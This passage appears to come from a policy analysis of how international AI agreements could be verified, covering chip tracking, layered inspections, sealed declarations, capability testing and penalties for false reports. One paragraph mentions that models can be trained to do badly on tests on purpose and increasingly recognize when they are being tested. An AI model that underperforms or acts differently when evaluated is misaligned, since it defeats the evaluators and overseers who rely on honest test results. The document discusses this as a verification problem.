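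Tracking chips from the factory may be more reliable than looking for data centers. Scher and Thiergart (2024) favor this approach in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* because a few companies control the supply of advanced chips, while developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites. Production records would also expose a party that claimed more chips than it could have bought. They would not help with chips sold before tracking began.

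A hidden project might be exposed when it tries to scale up. Scher expects that a secret laboratory with a few chips would want to use its discoveries in a large training run, and that the largest data centers would be monitored. Inspectors there could look for undeclared training methods. This check fails if the project has enough secret chips for the large run.

Baker and colleagues recommend six largely independent layers of verification: chip features, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. More layers catch more cheats but also produce more false alarms. Suppose three independent layers each flag 50% of cheats and 5% of compliant parties. Together they flag 88% of cheats and 14% of compliant parties at least once. If one party in ten cheats, a flagged party has only a 41% chance of being a cheat.

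Requiring at least two alarms raises that chance to 88%, but lets half of the cheats escape. Bluffing would weaken this rule, because one inflated declaration can set off alarms in several layers at once. The chip register would show a shortage, the power sensors would show too little activity, and an employee might report that the claimed project didn't exist.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they focus more on controlling declared chips than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to be the first part of an agreement to fail as dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips. Scher likewise calls secret data centers the hardest problem, especially once AI can do research without human experts. A secret program would then need only computing power, and would have fewer employees who might reveal it.

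### Designs that reduce the damage

Negotiators could ask parties to declare inputs instead of capabilities. Harack and colleagues prefer agreements about the "roots" of power, such as coal and steel, to agreements about tanks. Chips are easier to count than capabilities are to measure. A government could also report its chips honestly while staying ambiguous about what its best model can do, which would remove much of its motive to make a false declaration for deterrence.

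The weakness of declaring inputs is that the same chips can do more every year. If a dangerous training run needs 10,000 H100s today and better methods make training ten times as efficient, the run will need only 1,000, too few for satellites to find reliably. Declaring inputs also leaves states with a motive to inflate their baselines, and it gives inspectors no information about a breakthrough that needs few chips.

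Another option is a sealed declaration that inspectors open later. Scher suggests a cryptographically signed ledger of an organization's code, which works somewhat like the fingerprints that could prove knowledge of a software flaw. The party can't rewrite the record without leaving evidence, and much of the information will be out of date by the time others read it. The party also wouldn't know in advance which entries inspectors would open. If 10 of 200 entries are false and inspectors open 10 at random, they have about a 41% chance of finding at least one false entry.

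Sealing declarations would also let a government boast in public and report truthfully in private, so a bluff would not set off an alarm. But a seal only shows that nobody has changed the record since the government filed it. The record could have been false from the start, and a hidden project would never appear in it. By the time inspectors open the record, a forbidden system may be finished. Sealing also would not change how public boasts affect a race.

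Outside testing is the best remedy for inflated claims about capability, because the model has to perform the task. Testing can also suggest hidden work if a model is much better than its declared chips and methods should allow. Scher and Thiergart discuss how to make sure the tested model is the one its owner really uses, perhaps by running it on hardware that both governments trust. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough to resist a powerful state.

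Testing is much less effective when a party understates what its models can do. A party can train a model to do badly on purpose, and Scher warns that models are increasingly able to recognize tests. Researchers also can't accurately predict a model's capabilities from the resources used to build it, so a surprising score is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a violation. Testers can't evaluate a model that its owner keeps completely secret.

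Finally, an agreement could punish both concealment and exaggeration. The American Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' financial reports personally, with criminal penalties for false statements. Scher proposes something similar for AI organizations, with signatures from at least five employees in different divisions. If an inflated declaration is worth 2 units to a party and inspectors would expose it 40% of the time, the penalty must exceed 5 units to remove the incentive to lie. If hiding a project is worth 20 units and the chance of exposure is the same, the penalty must exceed 50.

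No court can easily impose a penalty of 50 on a major power. Scher also accepts that signed statements would not stop a highly competent adversary. Heavy penalties can also discourage corrections. Iraq's leaders feared that admitting old violations would bring more punishment, and a government that has overstated its AI might keep up the lie for the same reason. Giving parties a period to correct their declarations without penalty would help, but some would use it to exaggerate first and confess only if inspectors came close to discovering the lie.

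Penalties for over-declaration also create a problem for governments that don't know exactly how many chips their companies own. An official who is unsure whether the country has 90,000 or 110,000 chips could declare too many or too few. The agreement would have to allow a margin of error, and a 10% margin on 100,000 chips is enough to hide a data center with 10,000.
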